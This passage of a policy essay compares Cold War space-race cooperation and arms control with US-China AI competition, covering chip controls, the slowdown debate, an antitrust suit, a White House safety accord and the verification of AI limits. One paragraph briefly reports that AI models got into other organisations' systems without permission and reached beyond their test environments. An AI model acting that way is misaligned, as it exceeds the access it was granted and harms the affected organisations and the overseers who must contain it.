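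Cooperation on smaller projects went better. In 1962 Hugh Dryden of NASA and Anatoly Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to share weather satellite and space medicine data. *International Cooperation during the Space Race* (Cross, 2022) argues that Kennedy and Khrushchev left just enough room for this kind of diplomacy, and that scientists and space officials did most of it.

On 20 September 1963, Kennedy made the offer in public, asking the United Nations General Assembly why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition" and proposing a joint expedition. Smith (1963), in *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*, reported that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, called the speech "very good", but The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo* describes a backlash among Kennedy's own supporters in Congress. According to *The Partnership*,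 American opinion had mildly favoured cooperation the year before, but only if it did not interfere with reaching the Moon by the end of the decade.

Khrushchev answered in October. He said that his country had no plans to send cosmonauts to the Moon and did not wish to compete without thorough preparation, and he wished the Americans success. Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev No Plans to Put Soviet Astronaut on Moon* adds that his statement ruled out a joint flight. He was telling the truth about official plans. Smithsonian magazine dates Soviet backing for a Moon mission to 1963, but the government did not commit to a landing until August 1964. The offer therefore failed before the Soviet government had officially joined the race.

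Secrecy explains Khrushchev's refusal better. Some historians think he saw the offer as a ploy to open up Soviet society and learn its technical secrets. He had good reason to worry that a joint programme might show the Americans how weak his missile force was, because Soviet space rockets came out of the missile programme and he had boasted of far more missiles than he had.

In private, Khrushchev and his son Sergei agreed that a joint flight would save a great deal of money and protect Soviet prestige. According to TerraDaily, Sergei said decades later that his father had come round to the idea within weeks of rejecting it. This is a son's recollection, and Kennedy was shot dead on 22 November, before anyone could test whether Khrushchev would accept.

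Ten days before his death, Kennedy had asked NASA for detailed proposals. James Webb, the head of NASA, sent them to President Johnson in January 1964. They required "well-defined and comparable obligations for both sides" and protection for military secrets. By the end of April, NASA (1964) told Johnson that the Soviet government had not responded to the offer at the United Nations. The earlier agreement had so far produced only joint tests with Echo II, a communications satellite. According to a note in a collection of historical documents from NASA, the two countries never carried out the proposals for the Moon because the Soviet Union decided that year to race there itself.

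The American programme had helped to cause that decision. Sergei Korolev used Kennedy's commitment to demand more money for his own projects, and he lobbied for a Soviet landing until the government approved one. Kennedy had announced a race that the Soviet government had not agreed to, and three years later it joined. This is the clearest example in the space race of one side's belief in a race helping to create one. But Korolev also had his own reasons for wanting to go to the Moon, and Soviet leaders had an anniversary to celebrate.

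### From Webb's plea to Apollo-Soyuz

Three Apollo astronauts died in January 1967, and Komarov died in April. On the day Komarov died, Webb asked whether "full cooperation" could have saved all four men. His case was stronger than he knew, because the Soviet Union was still hiding Valentin Bondarenko's death in an oxygen fire in 1961. Exchanging accident reports would not have weakened either side's position in the race much. It probably would not have saved Komarov, though, because the Soviet engineers themselves did not know that his parachute would stick.

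Nothing came of Webb's suggestion, and each country went back to repairing its own spacecraft. *The Partnership* explains that the competitive motive for human spaceflight still outweighed the wish to cooperate.

Attitudes to cooperation changed once the Americans had won the race to the Moon. As the Apollo 11 mission neared its end in July 1969, NASA's new head, Thomas Paine, flew with President Nixon and Henry Kissinger and discussed the future of space exploration with them. According to *The Partnership*, Paine was thinking above all about cooperation with other countries. The American and Soviet space programmes signed an agreement in January 1971, and joint groups began comparing medical results from Soyuz and Apollo. Nixon later told a Soviet scientist, "It doesn't matter who is first because we will share the results". In July 1975 an Apollo and a Soyuz docked in orbit.

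Relations between the superpowers were improving generally in the early 1970s, so nobody can fully separate the effect of better relations on cooperation in space from the effect of the race ending. The National Security Archive finds that cooperation in space survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, which suggests that good relations were not essential once neither side was racing. Even so, the United States let the main agreement lapse in 1982, in protest at martial law in Poland.

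The United States and the Soviet Union were able to cooperate on some space projects while they were still competing. They agreed to share data in 1962, and by the spring of 1964 they had at least run the joint tests with Echo II. They signed a second agreement that year, just as the Soviet Union was joining the race to the Moon. But cooperation on the Moon landing itself had to wait. If AI follows the same pattern, rivals may be able to share accident reports and some safety research now, but a joint project to build superintelligence is unlikely while either side still hopes to win alone.

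### Chip controls and talks with China

American policy towards China in 2025 and 2026 combined restriction with diplomacy. The Biden administration had restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, and by its last years some officials believed that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance. They told Axios in January 2025 that they had calculated every move to keep China from winning. The Trump administration was more divided. David Sacks, then its AI czar, preferred Chinese AI to run on American chips, because otherwise China would learn to make its own. The controls nevertheless became tighter in November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, wherever those data centres are.

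The controls benefit the United States by leaving China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have. But they also give China reasons to hide the chips it has, to build its own chip industry and to distrust American talk of shared safety. American officials may then take the hidden chips and new factories as signs that China is racing. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection, warns more generally that measures to protect a country and measures to reassure its rival can work against each other. A government can still choose the controls, as long as it accounts for their effect on China when it interprets what China does next.

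Belief in a race did not prevent talks between the United States and China. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wrote in 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. Within days, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official discussions on AI, with Bessent leading them. By September they had a proposal to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents, according to a headline in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). In November Trump announced "joint guardrails" that he said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on.

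Incident warnings are the kind of cooperation Webb wanted in 1967. They would help both countries without requiring either to slow down. But a country would have to admit its failures to a rival, which might use them for propaganda or learn from them how advanced the failed system was.

### The slowdown debate

The debate of September 2026 was a harder test, because Dario Amodei was calling for slower progress, which would have slowed the race itself. A critic soon called his plan a gift to China. Rendall and colleagues cite a New York Times report of 14 September in which Trump argued that a smart president was all it took to rein in AI. Trump also insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, such a lead should have made it easier to slow down.

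The critics were right that China would gain if American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, and people should be free to say so without being accused of stirring up a race. But the objection is much weaker against a slowdown that depends on China doing the same, or one that uses up only part of a lead. Lawfare's complaint that talk of a race treats "every policy choice as a zero-sum sprint" fits the September debate fairly well. Calling the plan a gift to China ends the discussion before anyone has asked how much of its lead the United States would give up, or what it would get in return.

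People apply the same reasoning even to rules that would barely slow anyone. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China", and argues that this view has led the United States to sacrifice domestic regulation. Democrats use similar language. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Senator Maria Cantwell said, "we want to win against China", and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". People who talk this way can still favour rules, but they have to show that each rule won't slow development, which they can do for few safety rules.

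Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the Intelligence Rising games. Government teams tended to focus on competition with China, while laboratory teams focused on rapid development, and both neglected dangers that they could only have dealt with by cooperating.

### The antitrust suit

Competition law also makes it hard for companies to slow down together, and this obstacle has little to do with China. The law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, because customers usually lose when they do. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had entered into an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need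 not wait for one.

A public statement in favour of slower progress is very different from a secret deal, but the suit still gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a pause with each other. This is harmful in a trust dilemma, because a company that would gladly slow down if its rivals did cannot safely ask them whether they would and has to guess.

The government could reduce the problem without giving companies a general licence to collude. For example, it could let them discuss tests and safeguards but not prices, or set the pace itself so that they would not need to agree on one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on an exemption. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

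### The White House accord

On 29 September, eleven days after the suit, several of the same rivals signed an agreement at the White House. The signers of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence were Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of checks that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should have:

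1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

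The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The wording about hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and after Meta and OpenAI disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

The accord created no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. TechSpot found no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments, and noted that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. If Google never sees the results of OpenAI's audit, Google can't rely on the audit to trust that OpenAI is being careful.

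Still, the accord is evidence against the strongest version of Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry. Companies in fierce competition, under a president who talks constantly about winning, reached an agreement about safety within weeks of a public quarrel. They could probably agree because the accord does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI, so nobody has to give up any of the American lead. Belief in the race seems to have narrowed what the companies could agree on without preventing an agreement.

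On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". TechSpot reports that he thought the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The order is mostly branding, but it goes against advice Mueller gave a year earlier. Mueller urged the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do in war or diplomacy if its rival is already insecure, since a rival acts on what it believes. Chinese officials who read that America has entered "a new era of Super Intelligence" may know that this is a slogan, but some of them will have to plan for the chance that it is true. Mueller also concedes that the government has much less influence over such beliefs than AI companies, which attract investment by making large claims.

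### Limits agreed during a race

The superpowers agreed on several limits while competing hard. DPLA's *The Beginnings of Cooperation* treats the Cuban Missile Crisis as the catalyst. Less than a year later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. In his speech proposing the joint Moon flight, Kennedy also accepted a Soviet proposal to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons in spacecraft. The resulting treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967. The proposals that succeeded differed from those that failed mainly in what each side had to reveal to the other.

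| What the rivals tried to do | What each had to reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Almost nothing, since each could detect the other's tests from a distance | Treaty in 1963 |
| Ban underground tests as well | Parts of its territory | No agreement in 1963 |
| Keep nuclear weapons out of orbit | Very little | Treaty in 1967 |
| Share weather and medical data | Data of its own choosing | Agreements in 1962 and 1964 |
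| Fly to the Moon together | Rockets, launch sites and plans | No agreement |

The success of an agreement also depended partly on how much a country could gain by cheating. Neither side could easily have checked what the other put into orbit, but a bomb in orbit offered little that a missile did not. None of the successful agreements slowed the contest much. Both countries kept testing bombs underground and building missiles, and the race to the Moon continued. This history strongly suggests that rivals can agree to rule out particular dangers during a race, but it gives little reason to think they can agree to slow the race down.

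Some limits on AI are among the easier cases for cooperation. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues note that several countries have given similar assurances, but they doubt that every nuclear power would keep to them, especially a weak one that was losing ground. Such a promise is hard to check, but most leaders would give up little by keeping it, because they would not want to hand over that decision anyway.

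Countries would find it much harder to agree on limits on building more capable AI. A country that secretly broke such a limit might gain a great deal, and inspectors would need to see things that the country wants to hide.

### What verification would need

Before a government slows down, it will want to know that its rival has done the same. It therefore needs a measurable limit and a way to learn of any cheating early enough to respond. The measurement must also not reveal the secrets that make the rival want to keep inspectors out.

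In their chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why AI is a bad case for arms control. They consider how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Warships look different from cargo ships, so inspectors can count them without going aboard. Civilian and military nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, but nuclear work takes place at a limited number of special sites, so an inspector at a nuclear power station learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft.

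AI fails on both counts. The same model can plan deliveries or direct drones, and companies and armies use AI for almost everything. Vaynman and Volpe argue that an inspector would need to see algorithms, training data and how the owner uses the system, which would reveal a great deal about the country's economy and defences. They call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control. They therefore think an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would not work for the most general models.

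Their argument is strongest for agreements about how countries use AI. It is weaker for a limit on the total computing power a developer may use, because inspectors could count chips without reading any code. Satellite images alone would not be enough to verify such a limit. Cottier and Bye used them to estimate the computing power of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, and their range ran from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, too wide to show whether the site would have complied with a treaty cap of 100,000 per site. Inspectors inside the building could have found out in a few days, though they would still not have known what the chips were doing. Better algorithms would also gradually make any fixed cap less useful.

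Honest mistakes by inspectors would also cause trouble. Suppose inspectors visit 300 data centres a year and wrongly suspect 2% of those that comply. Even if every site complies, they will report about six false violations a year. Governments that trust each other will investigate these quietly, but governments that already believe they are in a race may treat the first one as proof of cheating. An agreement therefore needs to include, from the start, a private way to settle such disputes.

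Vaynman and Volpe would rather make military AI easier to recognise. They point out that American and Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles once stood on similar launch pads. By the 1970s both countries had moved their missiles into underground silos to protect them from attack, while space rockets stayed above ground because designers wanted them to carry more. Outsiders could then easily tell a missile from a space rocket, though nobody had made these choices to help arms control. Governments could deliberately create a similar difference by requiring military AI to run on separate hardware, carry a digital mark that inspectors can read, or keep a record of its reasoning that people can follow.

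To enforce such rules, Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of the leading states and companies. Members would audit each other and refuse to share military AI with outsiders who did not follow the rules. Companies might join to get access to government contracts and avoid losing markets. Vaynman and Volpe compare the cartel to the group of countries that supply nuclear technology, which began partly to keep commercial competition fair and later worked against the spread of weapons. They also argue that early promises of openness make later cheating harder. Iran, for example, had more trouble hiding its nuclear work because it had already accepted inspections.

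But a country that wanted to cheat would leave the mark off its secret military systems, so the cartel would still need a way to find unmarked ones. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that no major power will be far ahead of the others and that companies will keep announcing their breakthroughs. Both assumptions could fail if governments come to see AI as a race to a decisive advantage and start classifying the most important research.

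The cartel would also do little about the danger that most worries critics of racing, which is losing control of a superintelligence. That could happen at a company without any military use of the system. A limit on developing superintelligence would have to cover commercial data centres, and the rival's inspectors would have to go inside them.
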